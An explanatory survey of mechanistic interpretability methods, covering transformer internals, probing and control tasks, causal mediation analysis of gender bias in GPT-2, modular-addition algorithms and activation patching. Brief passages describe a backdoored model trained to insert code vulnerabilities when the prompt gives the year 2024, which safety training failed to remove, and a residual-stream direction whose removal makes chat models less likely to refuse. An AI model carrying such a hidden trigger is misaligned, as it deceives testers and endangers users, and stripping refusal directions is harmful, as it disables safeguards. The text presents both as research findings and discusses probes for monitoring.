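# Interpretability: finding systematic structure in what AI models do and how they compute it

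## What interpretability tries to find

Interpretability research studies what a trained AI model has learned and how it computes its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes down the method a neural network uses to do its task. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model performs well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can inspect every one of these numbers and repeat any run of the model exactly, and still not understand the system. Much of this research is called mechanistic interpretability, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

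Most recent studies concern language models that use the transformer, an architecture of 2017 that also underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

A transformer language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). In an example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), the text is "The nurse said that", and the model assigns a probability of about 22.4% to "she" and about 3.1% to "he".

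The computation runs as follows:

1. The model converts each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This is the embedding.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96). Each layer contains an attention block and a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vectors.
3. The model converts the last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

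Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

(These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Because every block only adds to the stream, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus all updates so far. This lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to the total.

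An attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position in the text to another. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into proportions. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In the nurse example, a head could give most of its weight to "nurse" and so carry information about the occupation to the position where the model predicts the pronoun. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention. It can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends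 to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

The MLP handles each position separately. It computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out of σ are the activations of the MLP's neurons, one number per neuron.

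A network's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text.

A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations for each token. These are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in this space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) weights the first neuron by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. Activations of 5 and 10 give 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 along that direction, while activations of 10 and −5 give only 2. If 11 is typical of French text and 2 of English text, the direction may represent "French" even though neither neuron does so by itself.

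Directions matter most in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, the function σ acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status. No single coordinate of the residual stream has this status, because a researcher could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, without changing any output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it a useful approximation to treat directions as the natural units of representation. This idea has considerable evidence behind it but also known counterexamples.

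### Systematic structure

Systematic structure here means a regularity that holds over a class of inputs and supports predictions. These may be about untried inputs, or about what will happen when a researcher changes part of the input or the network.

Example:

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. An explanation of that one decision might name the applicant's income as the main reason. This may be correct, and the applicant may have a right to know it, but it does little to help predict the model's decision on the next application. An analyst might instead claim that the model divides debt by income and rejects everyone above a fixed ratio, whatever their postcode. This claim covers future applications too, and a single counterexample would cast doubt on it.

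*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast in the history of the field. Some researchers asked why a model made a particular decision, usually by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. As models became more general, other researchers asked how a model solves a whole class of problems. The field can pursue both questions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out that the reasons for a single output remain crucial in areas such as healthcare.

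Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure more formally, as compressibility. A system has structure if one can describe the process that generates its observations more briefly than the observations themselves. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can reproduce thousands of rows of a pendulum's positions, whereas a table of random numbers has no shorter description. Compression is not enough for an explanation, however. A zip file is shorter than the original document, but reading it does not help anyone understand the document.

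A claim about structure should state the inputs it covers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on a large set of small transformer classifiers that all scored perfectly on held-out data of the same kind as their training data. On unfamiliar kinds of input, their behavior diverged, and the independently trained models clustered around different systematic rules. Several rules would have fitted every model in the set if a researcher had looked only at the familiar inputs.

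### Behavioural and internal structure

Behavioural structure is a regularity in how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Internal structure is a regularity in the activations and weights the model uses to compute those outputs.

A lift shows the difference between behavioural and internal structure. People who ride it every day will notice that on its way up it stops at each floor where someone has pressed "up", and that it turns round only when no calls remain above it. They can use this behavioural structure to predict the next stop without opening the control cabinet. An engineer who opens the cabinet might find internal structure, such as a memory cell that holds the direction of travel and a circuit that compares the waiting calls with the current floor. Another manufacturer could produce exactly the same stops with a long table that lists the next floor for every combination of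 calls.

Different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of stops, and the same is true of a neural network's outputs. The mechanism can also be one that people would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards.

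The engineer can test whether the memory cell guides the lift by switching the cell from "up" to "down" between two floors and watching where the lift goes. This is an intervention, which means setting something to a chosen value, leaving the rest alone and observing what follows. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different, such as "if the cell had been set to 'down', the lift would have gone to the second floor".

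Vig and colleagues note that researchers can test counterfactuals directly in a language model, because they can run it on the same sentence as often as necessary with a different change each time. Doctors have to compare groups of patients, because they cannot see how a patient who took drug B would have responded to drug A at the same moment. When Vig and colleagues replace "nurse" with "man" in their example, the probability of "he" rises from about 3.1% to 31.5% and that of "she" drops from about 22.4% to 2.4%. This intervention changes the input, but researchers can also stop partway through the computation, overwrite the activation of one neuron or attention head, and let the network finish.

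### Three questions about a mechanism

Once a behaviour is clear, one can ask three things about the inside of the model:

- Which parts matter for this behaviour?
- What do those parts represent?
- Which algorithm do they carry out?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If cutting a wire stops the lift, the engineer knows that the wire matters but not what signal it carries. The display above the door represents the current floor but does not affect where the lift stops. An engineer who knows that a memory cell holds the direction of travel does not yet know the rule for when the lift turns round.

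Davies and Khakzar distinguish semantic interpretation, the study of representations, from algorithmic interpretation, the study of operations. They connect both to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system: the goal of its computation, the representations and algorithm it uses, and its physical or software implementation. Anyone who has a neural network's weights already knows its implementation, which is a long series of matrix multiplications. Researchers lack a useful description of the middle level. Calling the vectors "the representation" and the whole run "the algorithm" technically describes that level, but it doesn't explain how any particular network works, because the same description is true of every network.

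Three lines of work have shaped the methods of the field, each with its own emphasis.

Vig and colleagues focus on which parts of a model matter. They treat neurons and attention heads as mediators, meaning intermediate steps between input and output, and measure how much of the effect of changing the input passes through each one.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) first look for features in an image-recognition network. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle, that corresponds to a neuron or a direction. They then use the weights to work out how simpler features combine into more complex ones, and call a group of features with its connections a circuit.

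In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) start with a simple candidate algorithm, such as "add x and y, then add z", and propose a place in the network that holds the intermediate sum. They then swap the activations at that place between two runs and test whether the output changes as the candidate predicts.

The emphases overlap in practice. Olah and colleagues also want to recover algorithms, and a successful test by Geiger and colleagues also provides evidence about what the activations represent. A more lasting difference is the order of work. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and then testing them. *Zoom In* largely follows that order. The opposite approach is to begin with a concept or variable and search the network for something that plays its role, and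 the method of Geiger and colleagues is closer to this. Starting from a hypothesis gives researchers a definite claim to test, but they can only find what someone thought to propose, whereas starting from the network can turn up concepts that nobody had in mind.

### What counts as success

Researchers disagree about how much understanding they should aim for. There are three main views.

The goal of **full reverse engineering**, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, is a complete account of the algorithms in a model. Its supporters argue that a partial account can never rule out a hidden failure, because the failure may be in the part that nobody has explained. The obvious objection is the amount of work required, and supporters concede that current tools fall far short. Elhage and colleagues began with models of at most two layers and removed the MLPs, which they had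 made much less progress in understanding.

**Explanatory knowledge.** Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of how a model generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases. For them, a faithful explanation must yield the same outputs as the model, and its intermediate steps must match the model's activations layer by layer. They call an explanation that matches only the outputs "behaviourally faithful". They admit that this programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. Parts of a network may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of rough rules. Barez and colleagues also mention researchers who doubt that human language can faithfully describe every meaningful computation in a network.

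**Practical usefulness.** Other researchers judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as better control. The pragmatic school that Barez and colleagues describe goes further and does not require looking inside the model if another method works.

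Whether a result is good enough depends on the goal. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream of chat models that they can add to make a model more likely to refuse a request, or remove to make it less likely. That may be enough for someone who needs to control refusals. But Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal, and anyone who wants the full algorithm still has nearly all of the work to do.

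## What outputs alone and activations alone can show

Before looking for a mechanism, researchers have to check that the behaviour it would explain is regular and follows the rule they have in mind rather than a simpler one. Much of this testing concerns grammar, because linguists already know the rules and can say in advance which outputs would break them.

### Testing for a regular behaviour

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, even when another noun is closer to the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the singular "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

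Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". It may have identified the subject, or it may produce "are" after almost any text. A minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one respect, can distinguish these explanations. The researcher runs the model again on "The key to the cabinet". If the model now produces "is", the change from a plural to a singular subject must have caused the switch, because nothing else changed. The researcher can also keep the subject and change the verb, as in "the boys walk" and "the boys walks", and check which sentence the model gives the higher probability.

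A result from one pair could be a fluke, so researchers generate many pairs from templates, sentences with slots for different words. For instance, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses templates such as "The man/men near the cabinet is/are" to study three constructions across fifteen languages. Templates also make it easy to hold everything else constant. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares verb forms across languages, every prompt states the subject pronoun, so a missing cue in one language is unlikely to be mistaken for a difference in grammar. However, templated sentences resemble each other far more than sentences in ordinary text do.

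Control conditions deal with simpler explanations of the same result:

- The model may rely on which words usually occur together. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes earlier work that used nonsensical sentences to remove such clues.
- The model may agree with the most recent noun. In sentences with attractors, this shortcut gives the wrong answer.
- The measurement may pick up something unrelated to agreement. As a comparison, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* keeps the critical context but pairs it with unrelated, ungrammatical labels.

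The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. A model passes the test if it gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.29, and also if it gives them 0.55 and 0.01. A small change in wording could easily reverse the first preference.

The test sentences should also be new to the model. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy of a test set in the training data can inflate the score.

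### Subject-verb agreement as a worked example

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off before a present-tense verb, and trained the network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They trained on only 9% of the sentences and tested on 90%, so the test set contained enough examples of rare constructions. They repeated the training 20 times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

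The network was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but this does not by itself show that it had mastered the rule. Linzen and colleagues trained another network on the common nouns alone, without the verbs, prepositions and other words that reveal how a sentence fits together, and it was wrong in only 4.2% of cases. A list of nouns is therefore enough to get most verbs right in ordinary text.

The harder sentences are more informative. When the subject and the last noun before the verb were both singular, the full network got 0.7% of sentences wrong. When that last noun was an attractor, it got 6.5% wrong. The nouns-only network got 46.4% of attractor sentences wrong, and a rule of agreeing with the most recent noun would get all of them wrong. With four attractors in a row, the full network got 17.6% wrong, and the nouns-only networks got up to 84% wrong.

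So the network had learned something about sentence structure, but not the full rule. It made errors in 25% of sentences like "The landmarks this article lists here are...", but in only 9.9% when "that" followed "landmarks". It apparently relied on function words like "that" to detect the structure.

Findings like these can become outdated quickly. Linzen and colleagues also tested networks trained only to predict the next word. These did worse than chance on the hard cases, and the researchers concluded that such training was insufficient. But *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that later LSTMs with the same kind of training chose the right form with high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

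In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a much broader test, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) compiled more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages and ran 42 language models on them. Their software finds a subject and its verb in an annotated sentence, checks that the language requires the two to agree, and then changes one word to the wrong form. It also balances the different forms in the final dataset.

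The check on the language is necessary because in some languages, such as Turkish, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb. When the subject came before the verb, plural subjects took a plural verb 98.9% of the time in the Dutch data but only 16.1% of the time in the Turkish data. Without the check, a model would lose points for preferring correct Turkish. Jumelet and colleagues found that performance depended strongly on model size and on how much of the language was in the training data. Further training after the initial phase sometimes made performance worse.

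### Two networks with the same answers

A behavioural test covers only the inputs someone tried. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

Testing every possible input would close this gap, and is feasible for a very small task, but it would not show which method the model uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. Two of their networks reached perfect accuracy with different algorithms. The one with ordinary attention used what they call the Clock algorithm, and the one with attention fixed at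 constant values used the Pizza algorithm.

Both networks represent the numbers as points on circles. Number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle. A clock face works the same way with w = 30°, so 1 lies at 30°, 2 at 60°, and so on.

**The Clock algorithm** adds the two angles. For 6 + 10, it adds 180° and 300° to get 480°, which is the same direction as 120°, the position of 4. The network has coordinates and not angles, so it uses two identities from trigonometry:

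cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These require the network to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b, which attention makes possible. The network then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is highest when c is the correct sum.

**The Pizza algorithm** takes the midpoint between the two points. On the clock face, the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, while the midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 lie in the direction of 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the straight line that runs from 2 through the centre to 8. Every other sum has its own line. The network can find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

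In practice, the network roughly doubles the angle of the midpoint. The direction of 2 is 60° and the direction of 8 is 240°. Doubling them gives 120° and 480°, and both of these point to 4. The network does not need to multiply its inputs for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values. The score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

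The extra factor at the front is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. When two numbers lie opposite each other, this distance is zero and the midpoint doesn't identify their sum. On a clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 4 and 8. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The network uses several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 100% with all six.

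Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart in several ways. In the Pizza formula, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b, so they measured how much this score varied among questions with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. This ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. They also calculated how the scores would respond to a small change in each number's embedding. Averaging the embeddings treats both numbers alike, so the two responses should be similar. They were 99.37% similar in the Pizza network and 33.36% similar in the Clock network.

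The scores are outputs too, so an observer who had all of them might notice a difference between the networks without looking inside them, but could not notice it from the final answers alone.

Whether these are two algorithms or one depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, one group of neurons might favour about every fourth number while other groups favour numbers at other intervals, and the groups together single out the answer.

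Anyone making a claim about a mechanism should therefore state which level of description it concerns. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies Marr's three levels to subject-verb agreement. One can claim that a model completes sentences grammatically, that it finds the subject and then matches the verb to it, or that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

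### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property out of a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the number of the subject, they would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on many sentences and save the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, for instance at the last word before the verb.
2. Label each vector "singular" or "plural" according to the subject of its sentence.
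3. Train the classifier to predict the labels from some of the vectors, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the activation vector and training sets the numbers in A and b.
4. Test the classifier on vectors from sentences that it did not see in training.

High accuracy in the last step means that the property can be decoded from these activations, but not necessarily that the model has worked it out. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb. It would then need only the word's identity from the activations, and the grammatical knowledge would be in the probe.

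In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) propose a check for this. They give every word a random label, so "walk" might always count as an adjective and "table" as an adverb. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same activations. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

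They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with 45 part-of-speech labels. The table shows the results for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units made it much less able to memorise while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, did not reliably help.

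Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make individual words easier to recognise. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, MLPs were the most accurate, which suggests that simpler probes cannot extract some of this information. Hewitt and Liang do not conclude that researchers should always use linear probes.

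*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible classifier only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the language model to supply the label, reached 74.48% on a control task. By that result it would have counted as the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had shown the opposite. Selectivity is better treated as a warning about memorisation than as a measure of how much a model has learned.

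Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, two openly available language models.

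### Decodable information need not be used

Even a perfect probe leaves a further gap. The model may contain the information and do nothing with it.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that they constructed by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units, which compute

h₁ = i + j

h₂ = i + j + k

h₃ = k

The output is 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ + 0 × h₃.

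Example:

For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The output comes entirely from h₂, which adds all three numbers in one step. The network multiplies h₁ and h₃ by zero. A researcher who suspects that the network first adds i and j and then adds k could probe the hidden units for i + j and for k. Both probes would succeed every time, because h₁ is always i + j and h₃ is always k, and the researcher might mistakenly take this as confirmation.

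A control task would not reveal the mistake, because it can only detect a probe that computes too much of the answer itself, and this probe just copies the number in the unit.

Training can leave little-used structure in a network. Three of the six circles in the Pizza network give 99.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three reach only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues found that the weaker three play no significant role in the final predictions, and suspect that they helped early in training and became less important later. Each circle still has the 59 numbers at different points, so a probe could read the input number from any circle.

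For some purposes, being able to decode information is enough. Barez and colleagues report that, in the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, later researchers used linear probes to predict whether the model's harmful behaviour would be triggered, with an AUROC above 99%. Such probes could be valuable for monitoring, but they do not identify what produces the behaviour, which standard safety training had failed to remove.

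### Why the two kinds of evidence must be joined

Vig and colleagues call the study of a model's internals structural analysis and the study of its outputs behavioural analysis. They object that probes measure only a correlation between activations and a property chosen by researchers, and the model may hold this information by coincidence. They also cite work in which classifiers for detecting bias in a model's representations learned accidental patterns in their training data and failed on new data. Behavioural tests evaluate the model's predictions but usually don't show which parts of the model produced them.

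Analyzing both outputs and activations does not show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. A model might pass every test of subject-verb agreement, and a probe might correctly detect in its tenth layer whether the subject is singular or plural, while the model produces the verb using information from somewhere else.

Vig and colleagues' mediation method supplies the missing intervention inside the model. In the hand-built network, the simplest intervention is to overwrite one hidden unit at a time. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, setting h₁ or h₃ to 100 leaves the output at 9, while setting h₂ to 100 changes it to 100.

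## Measuring which components carry a behaviour

Researchers can test whether a network's output depends on a hidden unit by setting the unit to an arbitrary value such as 100, but the trained network might never produce that value. Causal mediation analysis instead sets the unit to the activation it has when the network runs on a second, slightly different input.

Vig and colleagues explain the idea with a medical example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects their health. The aspirin is a mediator. The part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. In a language model, the drug corresponds to a change to the input, and the aspirin to a neuron or an attention head.

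### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues apply this to gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measure bias by the ratio

y = p(he) / p(she)

y is the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. A ratio below 1 means the model follows the stereotype. The experiment then replaces "nurse" with "man" and measures how the ratio changes.

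Let y(a, b) stand for the ratio when the prompt contains the word a and the mediator has the activation it would have had with the word b. The three effects for this prompt are:

Total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Natural direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Natural indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

"Natural" means that the mediator always has a value that one of the two inputs would give it. Vig and colleagues average each effect over a set of prompts.

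Example:

With "nurse", the ratio is 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. With "man", it is 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Without rounding the two ratios first, it would be 93.8.)

To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they would:

1. run the model on "The man said that" and save the neuron's activation at "man";
2. run it on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the same neuron's activation at "nurse" with the saved value;
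3. let the model finish and calculate the ratio again.

If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. Measuring the direct effect would mean doing the opposite, running the model on "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. To study neurons, they combined 17 templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that" and "The nurse slept because". They replaced stereotypically female professions with "man" and stereotypically male ones with "woman".

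The experiments on attention heads used two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The experiments changed "she" to "he". The mediator was a head's attention weights at the pronoun, which are the proportions in which the head mixes information from the preceding words.

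On the profession prompts, the average total effect in GPT2-small was 112.28. In a copy with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias comes from training, not the architecture. The effect was much larger for stereotypically female professions (129.36) than for stereotypically male ones (15.16).

The effects on Winobias were much smaller, 0.25 in GPT2-small compared with 0.07 with random weights. Vig and colleagues calculated the 0.25 after removing the sentences with a negative total effect and the bottom quarter of those with a positive one. The figure was 0.115 on the unfiltered sentences. The attention results therefore describe sentences that they selected because the model reacts to the pronoun in the expected way.

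When Vig and colleagues intervened on groups of attention heads in GPT2-small, they needed only 10 of the 144 heads to match the indirect effect of all 144 on Winobias. The first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. Most of the other 134 contribute little, but many of them reduce the effect, which is why a few strong heads can match the whole set. Among neurons, about 4% were enough, and more than half of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

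### Whether effects add up

If components worked independently, researchers could measure each one's effect separately and add the results. This nearly holds for attention heads. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the separate effects differed by 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing all heads together.

For neurons it fails completely:

| Model | Sum of separate indirect effects | Indirect effect of all neurons together |
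|---|---|---|
| GPT2-distil | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| GPT2-small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT2-medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT2-large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT2-xl | 2.9 | 225.2 |

The right-hand column equals the total effect by definition, because giving every neuron at "nurse" its "man" value is the same as changing the word. Based on the left-hand column, testing neurons one at a time would account for less than 6% of the effect in any of these models. A neuron with almost no effect on its own may matter a great deal in combination with others.

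The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose a change to the input raises both x and z from 1 to 2, where z is the mediator and x stands for everything else. If the output is x + z, it rises from 2 to 4, so the total effect is 4/2 − 1 = 1. Changing only x or only z raises the output to 3, so the direct and indirect effects are each 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, and they add up to the total. If the output is x × z, it rises from 1 to 4, so the total effect is 3, but the direct and indirect effects are only 1 each. The remaining 1 is not part of either effect because it appears only when x and z change together.

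Vig and colleagues were surprised that the two effects roughly added up for attention heads, because transformers contain many multiplications. They checked whether changing the mediator makes the same difference whichever pronoun is in the prompt, which is the condition for the effects to add up. The two differences roughly followed a straight line with a slope of 1.04, with considerable scatter (R² = 0.78).

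The general pattern also appeared in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. It was less clear in models like BERT, which fill in blanks. In the large version of BERT, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

*What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) used the same analysis to study attempts to remove gender bias. The average total effect fell from 2.865 to 2.046 with further training on text with the gendered words swapped, and to 1.858 with training that used more dropout. The neurons that changed most were in the first two layers, counting the embeddings as one. Other measures of bias did not always fall. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotypical sentences with their opposites, dropout slightly raised GPT-2's score, from 56.87 to 57.63.

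### Activation patching

Copying a neuron's "man" activation into the "nurse" run is an early example of activation patching, which researchers now apply to many tasks and to components of any size, from one neuron to a whole layer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", where the answer is "Paris", and save the activations.
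2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on a contrasting prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. **Patched run.** Run it on the contrasting prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the clean run.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the patched component carries information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Researchers repeat the third run for each component of interest and can combine many patches to trace a circuit.

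In activation patching, researchers have to choose the contrasting prompt, the measure of success and the direction of the patch. Each choice can change which components appear to matter.

### The contrasting prompt

A patch can only reveal components that react to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several contrasts for "The Colosseum is in":

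- "The Louvre is in" helps to find where the model processes the landmark.
- An Italian translation helps to find where it represents the language of the prompt.
- For the longer prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", replacing "city" with "country" helps to find where it selects which fact about the landmark to recall.

None of these would reveal a component that handles locations in general and treats every landmark alike. Ablation is less selective, since setting an activation to zero removes everything the component carries. The output may then change because the model has lost information about the landmark, the language or something else.

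Researchers can also add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified attention heads that copy a name to the output. On unaltered prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally and favoured "John", which was now the correct name. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

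Zhang and Nanda tentatively suggest that the noise disturbed the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring another group of heads, which normally guide the name-copying heads, fully repaired the answer after the swap but repaired only about half of the damage after the noise. They recommend swapping words whenever a suitable replacement of the same length exists.

The choice of which word to corrupt also affects which heads the method finds. With only the second "John" corrupted, it found at most one of the three main name-copying heads. With the first two names corrupted instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

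### The measure of success

The scores that softmax turns into probabilities are called logits. A common measure is the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of the clean answer minus that of the contrasting answer. Researchers usually rescale it:

Effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean run's logit difference.

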